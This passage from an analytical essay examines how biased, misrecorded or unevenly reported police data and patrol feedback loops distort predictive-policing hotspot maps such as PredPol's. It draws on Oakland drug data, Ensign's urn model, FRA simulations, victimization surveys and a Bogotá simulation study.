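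The objection about drugs accurately describes what PredPol said it did. Isaac and Lum replied, in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, that others were already forecasting such crimes. The National Institute of Justice had offered over $1.2 million in prizes for crime forecasts, and its street crime category included drug offences. A team led by George Mohler, a PredPol co-founder, was among the winners. The police in Hamden, Connecticut, had asked PredPol and its competitors to bid for a contract to predict drug crime and gang activity. According to Isaac's dissertation, a PredPol lobbyist wrote to San Francisco's police in 2012 and 2013 and listed drug crime among the things the company could predict.

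The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reports that four municipalities, including Birmingham, Alabama, and Fort Myers, Florida, used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021. PredPol's exclusion of drug crimes was therefore a company policy that some customers did not follow, and the software could forecast drug crime as readily as burglary.

Isaac and Lum's Oakland study still shows that a real, published algorithm will reproduce a heavy skew in real police records, and that nothing in its formula corrects the skew. But they did not audit a system that police were using. The Markup (2021), which later examined millions of PredPol's predictions, noted that the Oakland study included no actual PredPol predictions. The figures of two times and 1.5 times also cannot be applied to a burglary map, which relies mostly on victims' reports.

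HRDAG makes the wider claim that the same problem affects a model whether it learns from arrests, citizens' reports or both. The reasoning holds because victims call the police less often in some areas than in others, but the Oakland data cannot show how large the effect would be. PredPol's researchers accept part of the argument. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, agree that drug arrests could produce a feedback loop, but say most hotspot systems rely on crimes the public reports.

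Oakland set aside $158,400 over two years to buy PredPol. The police dropped the plan after an internal committee raised concerns about the software's effect on minority neighbourhoods and found no credible evidence that it reduced crime. In January 2021 the city council voted unanimously to ban predictive policing, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

### Records from unlawful policing

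Oakland's records were a lopsided sample of drug crime. Other records are wrong because officers broke the law in making them, for instance by planting evidence or stopping people because of their race. Using government investigations, court rulings and settlements, *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) identified 13 jurisdictions in the United States where police had developed or used predictive software during a period of documented misconduct.

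In nine of the 13 jurisdictions, records from the period of misconduct were available to train or inform the software. In the other four, the evidence was inconclusive. Richardson and colleagues wrote in an earlier draft that the nine systems "appear to have used" such records, but they dropped that claim from the published article. Police and vendors disclose so little about what goes into these systems that outsiders can seldom trace a particular record to a particular prediction.

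The strongest link between unlawful policing and a predictive system is in Chicago, where the city's Strategic Subject List scored people largely on their arrest records. The federal Justice Department and the American Civil Liberties Union both documented unlawful policing there in the same years. The case is good evidence about lists of people but only indirect evidence about hotspot maps.

In 2011, the Justice Department reported that New Orleans police had a pattern of unlawful stops, searches and arrests, and of excessive force that fell disproportionately on Black residents. It also compared the city's 2009 arrest figures with national averages and found a racial gap among young people too large to be explained entirely by differences in offending. The following year, the city signed a contract with the data-mining company Palantir. Officials' slides list the police records that went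 into the system, including calls for service, electronic police reports and the cards that officers fill in after stopping someone. Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned these records first.

The New Orleans system drew on police records of the kind that investigators had criticised. Its main purpose was to map social networks and identify gang members involved in shootings, and it is not known to have produced a daily hotspot map. The city also used it to choose sites for neighbourhood clean-ups and to increase the fire department's presence near schools in violent areas, but these decisions were not about where to send police patrols. Richardson and colleagues point out that the people the system identified as victims and perpetrators were overwhelmingly young Black men, the group that police had disproportionately targeted, but they accept that the match could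 have other explanations. New Orleans ended the contract in 2018.

In Maricopa County, Arizona, a federal court ruled in 2013 that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional, racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. There is no evidence that the sheriff's office ran predictive software. Several cities in the county did, however, and the question is whether the sheriff's records reached them:

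- **Mesa** signed a three-year contract with PredPol in 2016. It also used AZ Link, a regional data-sharing system that holds the sheriff's records. Nobody has confirmed whether any of those records were in the crime data that Mesa sent to PredPol.
- **Glendale** tried out another place-based system in 2012, using its own police data. It began sharing data with the sheriff through AZ Link only in 2016, so this pilot probably did not use the sheriff's records.
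- **Peoria** had used the hotspot system HunchLab since 2015, but no public documents describe what data went into it.

Of these case studies, Mesa comes closest to a hotspot map, but even there a link is only possible, and it would require more than a shared database. PredPol said that it excluded traffic citations, so an unlawful traffic stop would affect its map only if it led to a report of one of the crimes the software was forecasting. A stop that ended with a search and a burglary charge could do that.

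Misconduct can also keep crimes off the map. The Justice Department warned that the sheriff's practices had built a "wall of distrust" that made victims and witnesses less willing to report crimes. A neighbourhood could then have too many records of stops and too few of burglaries. Burglary forecasts would send it too few patrols, while a map of stops would make it look more criminal than it was.

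### Manipulated crime statistics

Police also have reasons to make crime look rarer than it is. Isaac cites a 1941 complaint that departments tend to report the facts that reflect well on them. He connects it with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it.

The best-documented modern case of manipulated crime statistics comes from New York. In the 1990s the city's police introduced CompStat, which combined computerised crime maps with weekly meetings where senior officers questioned commanders about their figures. Years later, more than a hundred retired captains and higher-ranking officers told two criminologists that the pressure to show falling crime had led some supervisors to manipulate the statistics. Richardson and colleagues describe precinct commanders who went to crime scenes to talk victims out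 of filing complaints. An independent audit that the department commissioned later confirmed the manipulation.

The same pressure raised the number of street arrests and summonses, which commanders wanted in order to show that police were in control. They wanted few serious crimes on the books because those figures went to the FBI. Some officers falsified records or planted drugs to meet quotas. A map of serious crime would therefore miss hotspots where commanders had discouraged complaints, while a map of drug offences would show false hotspots where officers had invented offences.

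Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. Nobody caught the error until 2015, when the department was already working with PredPol. Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the software used the affected records. The software forecast only burglary and car crime in the published Los Angeles trials, so misfiled assaults could not have changed the hotspots it predicted in those trials. Similar errors could have changed the hotspots in a city such as Plainfield, where the software forecast aggravated assault together with robbery.

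### How many wrong records does it take?

In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), P. Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist and co-founder of PredPol, tries to measure how much misrecording the model can tolerate. He begins with how police learn about a burglary. If the victim calls, or an officer notices a broken window and knocks on the door, the officer meets the victim. An officer biased against that person might play the crime down, perhaps by recording the burglary as vandalism or discouraging a report. If the officer catches someone in the act, or finds stolen goods during a traffic stop, the officer meets a suspect, and bias against that person might lead the officer to record a trespass as a burglary.

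Bias against victims would take crimes off the map and lead to fewer patrols, while bias against suspects would add crimes and lead to more. Brantingham expects downgrading to be much more common, because police learn of most crimes from the public. He presents this as a hypothesis, since nobody has good figures for what share of crimes they learn of that way. A downgrade may not always remove a crime from the map. The Kent trial forecast criminal damage as well as burglary, so a burglary recorded as vandalism might still have counted there.

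For the simulation, Brantingham used the self-exciting model to generate 620 crimes in one place, with settings he had chosen so that he knew the right answers. He deleted 2% of the crimes at random, as if officers had downgraded them to a type that the software ignores, and had the software estimate the settings again. He did this five times, then repeated the exercise with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the crimes. To simulate upgrading, he added crimes in the same proportions.

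He also measured how much the estimates vary when the records are perfect. He generated five complete sequences from the same settings and used the range within one standard deviation of their average estimate as his benchmark.

Deleting crimes lowered the estimated background rate linearly. Theta, the average number of crimes that one crime triggers, first rose because the remaining crimes looked more clustered, and then fell. With one small exception, the average estimates stayed within the normal spread until about 20% of the crimes were missing. Adding crimes raised the background rate and lowered theta, because extra crimes at random times blur the clusters. The change was large enough to matter once the added crimes exceeded about 5% of the total.

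These thresholds are probably too reassuring. Brantingham's settings produce an average of 1.25 crimes a day in a single place, more than 200 times the rate in an average cell of the Southwest division of Los Angeles. A single missing record matters far more in a cell with so few crimes. He also deleted records evenly across the sequence, which he admits is not particularly realistic. He thinks the results might be quite different if officers were more likely to downgrade crimes that came in clusters.

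A bigger problem is judging errors against normal variation, because an error within that range can still do harm. Random variation pushes some cells up and others down, and it changes over time, but a recording error can keep pushing the same cells down. If officers downgrade a tenth of the burglaries in one neighbourhood and none elsewhere, they lower the scores of that neighbourhood's cells month after month. No single cell would look unusual, but the neighbourhood would keep losing hotspot boxes.

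The effect of under-recording on the map also depends on how cells rank. If every officer in the city downgraded the same share of crimes, all the scores would fall together and the same cells would tend to stay on top. Brantingham notes that a cell that always ranks near the top can lose many records and keep its box, while a cell that hovers between twentieth and twenty-first place can lose its box because of a small bias. Cells A and B from the earlier example were in this position, with scores of 0.144 and 0.128. The model's average score for a cell matches the rate of recorded crime there, so if police left out about 11% of A's crimes and recorded all of B's, the gap would on average disappear.

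Such errors are still small compared with the skew in Oakland's drug records, where some areas had 200 times as many arrests as others. Partly miscoded burglary reports will mostly cause errors in a map's borderline cells, but drug records this skewed could make nearly the whole map wrong.

Real departments have come close to Brantingham's threshold for missing crimes. In 2014, police in England and Wales left about a fifth of reported crimes unrecorded. That figure is a national average, but missing records distort a map most when the share differs between neighbourhoods. A force can have a respectable average while officers in one district leave far more burglaries unrecorded than officers in another.

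## How can a map's predictions distort the data it learns from next?

Once officers start using a map, it affects its own records through a feedback loop. Officers go where the map sends them and write up what they find, and the software uses those reports for its next forecast.

PredPol's formula comes from the study of earthquakes, where a forecast doesn't affect which earthquakes are recorded. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats a remark from an article by Haskins that "you have seismographs everywhere", so they pick up an earthquake wherever it strikes. Crime forecasts, however, change where officers go, and a drug sale that nobody reports is recorded only if an officer sees it.

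HRDAG, which published the Oakland study, argues that even records that start out representative will become unrepresentative once police use the algorithm.

### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the loop to a model that can be solved on paper, with one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for recorded incidents in A and black balls for those in B. Each morning someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and the officer spends the day in the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. With 30 red balls and 10 black ones, the officer has a 75% chance of going to A.

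In the model, patrols are allocated successfully when each area's share of patrols equals its share of crime. The model assumes that officers find crime at an area's true rate and that this rate never changes.

If two areas have equal crime, patrols should split evenly between them. A Pólya urn models the feedback between patrols and records. Each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, and the share of red balls is one area's chance of getting the next patrol. That share eventually settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. An urn that starts 80% red will end, on average, 80% red. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely. If it starts with 100 of each, about two runs in three end with a red share between 46.5% and 53.5%.

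A department with many past records would therefore keep its old split between areas almost exactly, whether that split reflected differences in crime or in past patrols. The new records can't correct it, because the officer finds more crime in A only by going there more often.

Now suppose a day's patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. A should get 10 of every 21 patrols, or 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues proved that if only discovered incidents are added to the urn, all the patrols end up in B. This happens because each patrol in B is slightly more likely to find a crime, and each crime found there brings more patrols.

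That result shows where the urn ends up in the very long run, but a police department would also need to know how fast it gets there. With such similar rates, the change is extremely slow. Starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring luck, the urn needs 20,480 black balls before they outnumber the red ones two to one. At one find every nine or ten days, that takes nearly 800 years. For any real department, luck in the first few months would matter far more. With rates of 10% and 20%, the urn reaches two to one, the correct split, after about 250 days and three to one after about 600.

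### Adding the public's reports

In the fuller version of the model, the urn takes in discovered incidents from the area the officer visits and reported incidents from both areas. The symbols are:

- **x** is the share of patrols that area A gets in the long run.
- **d_A** and **d_B** are the rates at which an officer discovers crime during a day in A or in B.
- **r_A** and **r_B** are the daily rates at which residents report crime in A and in B.
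- **w_d** and **w_r** are the weights that the software gives to a discovered and a reported incident. They add up to 1.
- **D** = w_d (d_B − d_A) measures how strongly discovered incidents pull patrols towards B.
- **R** = w_r (r_A + r_B) is the total weight of the reports that arrive in a day.

On an average day, A gains x w_d d_A from discoveries and w_r r_A from reports. B gains (1 − x) w_d d_B and w_r r_B. The split stops moving when A's share of the new balls equals its share of the balls already in the urn, which is x. Writing that condition out and collecting the terms gives:

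D x² − (D + R) x + w_r r_A = 0

Only one solution of the quadratic equation lies between 0 and 1. When B has more crime, it is the smaller root.

With crime rates of 10% and 11% and equal weights of 0.5, D is 0.005, R is 0.105 and the last term is 0.05. The smaller root is 0.464, so A gets about 46.4% of the patrols instead of 47.6%. Over 1,000 days, the officer spends 464 days in A and finds about 46 crimes, while residents there report 100. In B, the officer finds about 59 and residents report 110. A has 146 of the 315 new records, or 46.4% before rounding, so the patrol split stays the same.

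The reports have stopped the runaway, but they haven't removed the distortion. It grows as discovered incidents gain weight:

| Weight of discovered incidents | Area A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 (reports only) | 47.6% (the correct share) |
| 0.5 | 46.4% |
| 0.9 | 37.6% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% |
| 1 (discovered only) | 0% |

When the weights are equal, the error is little more than one patrol in a hundred, which no department would notice. The errors are alarming only near the bottom of the table.

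Most software doesn't set such weights deliberately, but the mix of crimes it forecasts has the same effect, because the formula depends only on each weight multiplied by its rate. If officers discover nine drug offences for every one that the public reports, equal weights act like weights of 0.9 for discovered offences and 0.1 for reported ones. Officers discover few burglaries, so a burglary forecast falls near the top of the table. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists feedback loops among the risks of hotspot mapping and describes them as worse for offences that officers discover, for example through stop and search.

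### The Oakland runs and the proposed repair

Ensign and colleagues tested the model on the Oakland drug records. They compared the area with the most recorded incidents (609) separately with the area with the second most (379) and with one picked at random (7). They used Isaac and Lum's survey-based estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. By those estimates, the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols when paired with the second and 61.0% when paired with the random one.

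The urns start out skewed toward the area with the most police records, which accounts for 61.6% of the balls in the first pairing and 98.9% in the second. In the second pairing, that area has 87 times as many records as the randomly chosen area but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime.

The researchers ran the urn model 1,000 times and PredPol's published algorithm 300 times. Using only discovered incidents, both models sent the officer to the busiest area more often than its share of the crime justified. The PredPol result comes from a simulation, so it shows how the algorithm responds to such records, not what happened in any city.

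The repair changes only the records that the software receives. When an officer discovers a crime, the department discards it from the training data with a probability equal to the chance that the officer was sent to that area. If A had a 75% chance of a patrol and B had a 25% chance, the software receives a quarter of the crimes discovered in A and three quarters of those discovered in B.

Discoveries in A reach the software at a rate of 0.75 × 0.25 × d_A, and those in B at 0.25 × 0.75 × d_B. The patrol terms multiply to the same number, so the difference comes from the crime rates. In the example with 10% and 11%, A's share returns to 47.6%. The repair also brought the Oakland runs back towards their correct shares. A department could use the repair without knowing a vendor's formula.

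It would still need two things that departments often lack: a record of whether an officer or a member of the public raised each incident, and a known chance of patrol for each area, strictly between 0 and 1. Plainfield's reports, for instance, did not record who raised the incident. On a map that always marks the top 20 cells, a marked cell has a patrol chance of 1 if officers follow the map, so the rule would discard every crime officers discover there. The software would then learn almost entirely from crimes the public reports. To use discoveries at all, the department would have to send some patrols at random.

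The rule also needs adjusting for more than two areas. If three areas have patrol chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, the rule gives their discoveries weights of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, which still favours the areas with more patrols. Keeping discoveries in inverse proportion to the patrol chance would make the weights equal.

### More areas and more officers

Real police forces have more than one officer and two areas, so it matters whether the loop persists in a larger model. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), tested this independently by simulating the loop in invented cities.

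The agency began with two districts with equal crime, and sent 20% of its patrols to one and 80% to the other. When patrols followed the recorded crime in proportion, as in the urn, the split stayed at 20 to 80. The researchers then replaced the proportional rule with naive Bayes, a simple machine learning method that estimates the most probable category from past cases. After about 40 weeks, all the patrols were in the district that had started with 80%.

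When the two districts started level, chance decided which one ended up with all the patrols. Each did so in five of the ten runs. It took 75 weeks in some runs and over 400 in one, much faster than the urn's 800 years, even though here there was no difference in crime to amplify. A rule that favours whichever area is ahead, such as marking the top cells on a map, turns a small lead into a large one.

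FRA then simulated 25 cells, using a self-exciting model like PredPol's and sending most patrols to a fixed number of top-ranked cells. All 25 had the same true crime rate, but five began with 50% more recorded crime. FRA assumed that police record only a third of crimes and that a patrol makes detection five times as likely. After a simulated year, the predicted rates had risen in those five cells and fallen in the others, and the pattern held through the second year.

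In another run, the starting records matched the true crime rates exactly, but the model still overestimated crime in the top cells after a year. It did the same for the top 20 cells in a version with 138 cells. This supports HRDAG's argument about representative data. The fivefold figure is an assumption, though, and a smaller figure would weaken the feedback loop.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Chapman and colleagues simulated PredPol on crime spread at random, with patrols in the ten top-ranked regions. Clearer hotspots had formed after 48 days. When Chapman and colleagues tried to remove the feedback by using random crime data, no hotspots formed. Semsar and colleagues also find a feedback loop in their own simulation of Baltimore.

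*FairSense* (2025), a tool for testing how fairness changes over time, simulates the feedback loop on a larger map, with extra police in the top 50 cells. In the simulation, officers are more likely to discover incidents near a hotspot. According to the paper, a loop can start without any prejudice in the police records, because a brief rise in crime or a wrong prediction can be enough to send more police to a place.

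Real maps also limit the loop. Brantingham points out that extra records cannot add a prediction to a cell that already has one, so a cell that is always in the top 20 gains no more boxes from them. The loop matters most for cells near the cut-off. In the earlier example, cell B got the box because nobody had recorded cell A's latest crime. Suppose an officer now discovers one crime in B, which raises B's score by 0.05, from 0.128 to 0.178. If police then record A's missing crime, A's score rises only to 0.144. Both scores fade at the same rate, so B stays ahead until police record another crime in A.

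Officers also spend much less time in a marked cell than the officer in the urn model does. PredPol advised about six minutes an hour, and in one large American city, commanders told patrols to visit marked cells between calls. Of the 1,924 cells the software marked there for day shifts over about nine months, almost half were on the map for fewer than six shifts and about 6% for more than 100. Permanent lock-in could have affected only a small minority of these cells, and some of those may have stayed on the map because they had a lot of crime.

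*Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (2018) offers a mathematical solution for many officers and districts. It assumes that each officer can make a limited number of arrests, so the police see only the offenders they have enough officers to catch. If ten officers can make one arrest each and they make three in total, the district had three offenders, but if they make ten, it had at least ten. The paper's algorithm learns only from arrests in its own earlier deployments and provably overcomes the loop. The paper also tests it on crime data from Philadelphia.

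Unlike the urn, that algorithm aims to give two people who commit the same crime in different districts roughly equal chances of arrest. This does not necessarily mean matching patrols to each district's share of crime. Semsar and colleagues mention a third proposal, by Mashiat and colleagues, which gave about 45% of the police to an area with a crime rate of 0.3 and the rest to one with a rate of 0.7. The "correct" share in Ensign's model therefore depends on a choice about fairness as well as a calculation.

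### When reports or discoveries are uneven

Ensign and colleagues assume that residents in both areas report crime in proportion to its true rate. If B's residents instead report only half as large a share of their crimes as A's do, the formula sends 63% of the patrols to A, although A has less crime. This example keeps the crime rates at 10% in A and 11% in B, and the weights equal.

The feedback loop contributes almost nothing to that error. Reports alone would give A 64.5%, and the discovered incidents lower that share slightly. Ensign's filter would bring it down only to about 60%, because it changes only the discovered incidents. FRA found the same effect in its simulations. When crime was nearly equal but one neighbourhood reported more than twice as much of it, the neighbourhood with less crime could get most of the patrols.

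Officers may also find crime more easily in some places than in others. They can see street dealing from a patrol car, but not dealing inside a flat. When FRA removed reporting from its simulation and made crime more visible in one neighbourhood, all patrols could end up there even if it had less crime overall. The filter corrects only for how often officers visit an area, so it can't fix differences in how visible crime is.

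### If patrols prevent crime

The urn model keeps each area's crime rate the same however many patrols it gets. In effect, it assumes that patrols don't reduce crime, whereas police use hotspot maps because they believe patrols do. In Los Angeles and Kent, Mohler and colleagues tested how much police can disrupt hotspots that move. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, rates patrols directed by forecasts of where hotspots will be as "Promising" because crime fell in a controlled trial.

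A patrol adds records to a marked cell when officers discover crimes, and removes records when it prevents crimes that residents would have reported. Whether the count goes up or down depends on the type of crime. Suppose residents of a cell would report r crimes, and a patrol would discover d more if it deterred nobody. If the patrol prevents a fraction p of all these crimes, the cell produces (1 − p)(d + r) records with a patrol and r without one. The patrol raises the count only when p is smaller than d / (d + r), the share of the patrolled cell's records that come from officers' own discoveries.

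If officers discover one burglary for every nine that victims report, the loop reverses once patrols prevent more than 10% of burglaries. If officers discover 19 of every 20 recorded drug offences, patrols would have to prevent more than 95% of those offences to reverse the loop. The objection that patrols deter crime is therefore strong for the crimes PredPol said it forecast and weak for the drug crimes in the Oakland data.

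The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), which studies a change that a large American police department made in November 2019. The department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used to choose its daytime PredPol boxes. Officers received the new boxes, but the software kept calculating the old ones in the background. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had received with boxes that the same method chose but nobody saw, while controlling for each cell's crime history.

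Serious property and violent crime fell by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes per shift, nearly 30% of the average of 9.3. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to a drop of nearly 6 incidents. Shots-fired calls rose by 0.51 to 0.58 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of 0.49. Reported traffic incidents also seemed to rise, although that result is weaker. Jabri had no data on where officers went, so the figures measure the effect of sending a box to officers, whether or not they visited it.

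Jabri concludes that the direction of the loop depends on which crimes the forecast uses. The department fed shots-fired calls into its software, and police presence in a box may increase those records. Residents may report more gunfire when police are nearby, and officers may hear it themselves, so one box could help to justify the next. The city's software did not use traffic incidents, but a department that did use them would probably create a loop like the Oakland one.

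Deterrence distorts the records in the opposite direction, by making patrolled cells look safer than they would be without patrols. Suppose cell G would have 10 burglaries a month without patrols and cell H would have 8, and a patrol prevents 30% of them. With a patrol, G records 7. A map of last month's records now ranks H first and moves the patrol there, where it prevents 2.4 burglaries a month instead of 3. G goes back to 10, and the patrol returns. With a year-long training window, the swings would be slower and smaller. The self-exciting formula can't avoid this mistake, because it treats a cell that has few burglaries because of patrols the same as one that always had few.

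*Examining the Modeling Framework of Crime Hotspot Models in Predictive Policing* (2021) reviews simulations that include deterrence by multiplying the crime at a place by a number between 0 and 1, which depends on how many officers are there. The multiplier is 1 when police have no effect and falls towards 0 as more officers arrive. The program then searches for the deployment of a limited number of officers that minimises crime. These models track all crime, including crimes that nobody would record, so they address the objection about deterrence but not the problem of crimes the police fail to see.

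A patrol may also push crime elsewhere. The model for allocating officers in *Proactive Policing* (2026) allows for both this and the opposite effect, in which a patrol's benefits spread to nearby places. The evidence is mixed. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025) cites 2017 research in which extra crime within 250 metres more than cancelled out any reduction at the target, with property crime moving "around the corner". Jabri found no such shift. Serious crime fell by 19% when each box was counted together with the eight around it.

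With 150-metre cells, crime that moves 250 metres lands in a different cell. The marked cell's count would fall and a neighbouring cell's would rise, and the software would treat this as a hotspot that had moved by itself.

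## Does using only victims' reports remove the bias?

PredPol told its critics that its software used neither drug offences nor arrests. According to Akpinar and colleagues, the maker of HunchLab, a rival hotspot system, similarly said that its models covered property and violent crime and that its data came from victims. If nearly every record starts with a report from the public, patrols can't do much to inflate the counts in the places they visit.

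The mathematics of the feedback loop partly supports this argument. In Ensign's urn model, the software splits patrols correctly when it uses reports alone. Officers also seem to create few of the relevant records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) cites older research in which victims or witnesses reported around 80% of the crimes that reached the police, while officers at the scene reported about 6%.

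In practice, vendors choose records by type of crime, which only roughly separates victims' reports from incidents the police found themselves. A patrol that comes across a stolen car, for example, still adds a car theft to the data.

The argument also depends on residents everywhere reporting the same share of crimes, called the reporting rate. A cell's recorded crime count is roughly its true count multiplied by its reporting rate, so if the rate varies between cells, their ranking depends partly on how willing people are to call the police. A cell with 100 crimes and a reporting rate of 13% produces 13 records, so it ranks below a cell with 50 crimes and a rate of 28%, which produces 14.

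### How much crime do victims report?

Police files can't show what share of crimes are reported, because they don't contain the crimes that nobody reported. Researchers estimate this reporting rate by asking a sample of the public whether they have been victims and whether the police found out. The largest American source is the National Crime Victimization Survey. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives its latest published reporting rates.

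| Type of crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| All violent crime | 45% | 48% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |
| All property crime | 30% | 30% |

The large swings for robbery and rape are hard to believe. Akpinar and colleagues quote 2018 reporting rates of 63% for robbery and 25% for rape, so 2023 looks like the odd year for both. The 2024 figures also come from half the usual sample, about 109,000 people, because the government was testing a redesigned questionnaire on the other half. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason that reporting of violent crime other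 than simple assault rose from about half to 60%. The property figures are steadier because property crime is much more common.

These differences can skew a map even if people in every neighbourhood behave the same way. At the 2024 rates, a cell with 40 burglaries and a cell with 22 car thefts would each produce about 16 reports. Software that pools the two offences and counts each report equally would score the cells about the same. A map of burglary alone avoids this problem.

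The survey also leaves out children under 12, people in prisons or nursing homes, homeless people and foreign tourists, as statistician Sharon Lohr explains in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics* (2025). Homeless people and tourists may well be common victims in the busy central streets that hotspot maps mark.

The real reporting rates may be lower than those in the table. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) shows that, for 2024, the redesigned questionnaire found 62% more rapes and sexual assaults than the old one and 31% more thefts in the "other" category. Asher (2026), in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, points out that the gap was generally larger for crimes that often go unreported. If most of the additional crimes were never reported to police, the old survey overstated the share of crimes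 that victims report. Car theft doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since most victims report it and the new questionnaire still found 42% more. The preliminary 2025 release contains no reporting rates, and the final figures are due in 2027.

### Who reports, and where

In 2024 the police learned of 22% of violent crimes against 12- to 17-year-olds, but 58% of those against people aged 65 or over. If those rates held locally, a park where the victims are teenagers would need more than two and a half times as many assaults as a street where they are elderly to produce the same number of reports.

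Victims are also more likely to report serious violence. The reporting rate was 60% when the victim was injured and 70% when the offender had a weapon, compared with 48% for violent crime overall. A police department might welcome this skew because it gives more weight to the crimes the department most wants to prevent.

The evidence on neighbourhoods is less consistent. Between 2020 and 2023, about 38% of violent crimes against people living in urban areas reached the police, against 43% in suburban and 51% in rural areas, according to the Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Justice Department. Reporting varies less consistently with poverty. The reporting rate for violence against people in households earning under $25,000 was 39% in 2023, below the national average, and 56% in 2024, above it. Akpinar and colleagues review research that links neighbourhood disadvantage to lower reporting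 of simple assaults, but not of robberies or aggravated assaults.

In the survey, the police learned of violent crimes against Black victims at least as often as those against other groups, though many people would expect Black communities to report least, given their history with the police. In 2024, the police learned of 51% of violent crimes against Black victims, 48% of those against white and Hispanic victims, and 40% of those against victims in the combined Asian and Pacific Islander category. In 2023, the figure was also highest for Black victims, at 56%, compared with 42% for white victims. The margins of error are wide, and the 2024 gap between Black and white victims is too small to mean much. But an earlier study by Xie and Lauritsen, which Akpinar and colleagues cite, found a clearer pattern. Victims or others reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and offender were Black,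 and between 25% and 33% for other racial pairings.

If that pattern holds for the crimes on a map, software trained on victims' reports would tend to mark too many cells in Black neighbourhoods for the amount of crime there. National averages can't show whether it holds in a given city, because Black victims in one neighbourhood may call the police often while those a mile away have stopped calling.

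Police actions can also quickly change how often people report crime. In Milwaukee, Desmond and colleagues found that residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, were far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. Another study found that people whom police had approached on their own initiative were less likely to report later crimes, and that the effect was stronger for African Americans and poorer people. So victims' reports are not fully independent of patrols. If officers respond to a marked cell by stopping many people, they could reduce reports from it, and the software would treat the drop as a fall in crime.

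### The Bogotá simulation

Akpinar and colleagues needed reporting rates for different parts of one city to measure how uneven reporting changes a map. The American survey is too coarse for that, so they used one from Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents twice a year. In the first half of 2014, the share of residents who had been victims of a crime ranged from 5% to 18% across the city's 19 urban districts. The share of those victims who had reported it ranged from 13% to 33%.

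Police records built from these answers would be misleading. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of those victims had gone to the police. In Usme, 9% had been victims and 33% of them had reported it. About 2.3 of every 100 residents in Usaquén therefore reported a crime, compared with about 3.0 in Usme, so Usme would look more dangerous even though its residents were half as likely to have been victims.

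The researchers simulated the crimes, because they needed to know where every one of them happened, including those nobody reported:

1. They generated six years of crime with a self-exciting model, starting from 14 centres spread across the city.
2. In each district they deleted crimes at random until the total matched the district's population and its share of victims. They scaled the population down to a fortieth to save computing time.
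3. From what remained they drew the reported crimes at random, using each district's reporting rate. In Usaquén they kept 13% and in Kennedy 28%.

They then trained one self-exciting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each was trained on 1,500 days of records, within the two to five years that PredPol recommended. Every day for 189 days, each model ranked the city's one-kilometre-square cells and marked the top 50, about 5.7% of the city. The researchers repeated this 50 times with new simulated crimes. They used the same kind of model to generate the crimes and to predict them, so that any remaining errors would come mostly from the missing reports.

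The model given all crimes predicted about the right number of hotspots in every district. The model given only reported crimes shifted hotspots from districts with low reporting rates to districts with high ones. On average, Usaquén got 20.4% of its true number of hotspots, while Kennedy got 126.1%, about 3.3 too many a day. The model using only reported crimes also marked cells as hotspots in districts that had no true hotspots that day. In Antonio Nariño, where victims reported 33% of crimes, this happened more than three times as often as with complete records.

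A second measure is how much true crime a cell needs before it is marked as a hotspot. Each day, the researchers took the marked cell with the least true crime in each district. With complete records, this threshold was around 0.5 expected crimes a day in every district that regularly had hotspots. With only reported crimes, it was 0.73 in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where victims report 15% of crimes, and 0.27 in Kennedy. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe therefore needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to get a patrol.

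The two reporting rates alone would produce a ratio of only about 1.9, and some of the gap between that and 2.7 probably comes from the measure itself. On average, 48% of Kennedy was marked, and with so many marked cells, at least one is more likely to have been marked by chance, which lowers the minimum. The 2.7 figure is therefore better evidence of the direction of the error than of its exact size.

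The map's errors did not follow the districts' wealth. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's richest districts, and the researchers suggest that its victims report less partly because more of its crime is burglary and theft, which people may see as less serious. Ciudad Bolívar, which has large slums, also had a below-average reporting rate, at 17%. The districts with too many hotspots included middle-class Antonio Nariño and working-class Kennedy. Correcting the map on the assumption that missing reports always hurt the poorest areas would have changed it in the wrong places.

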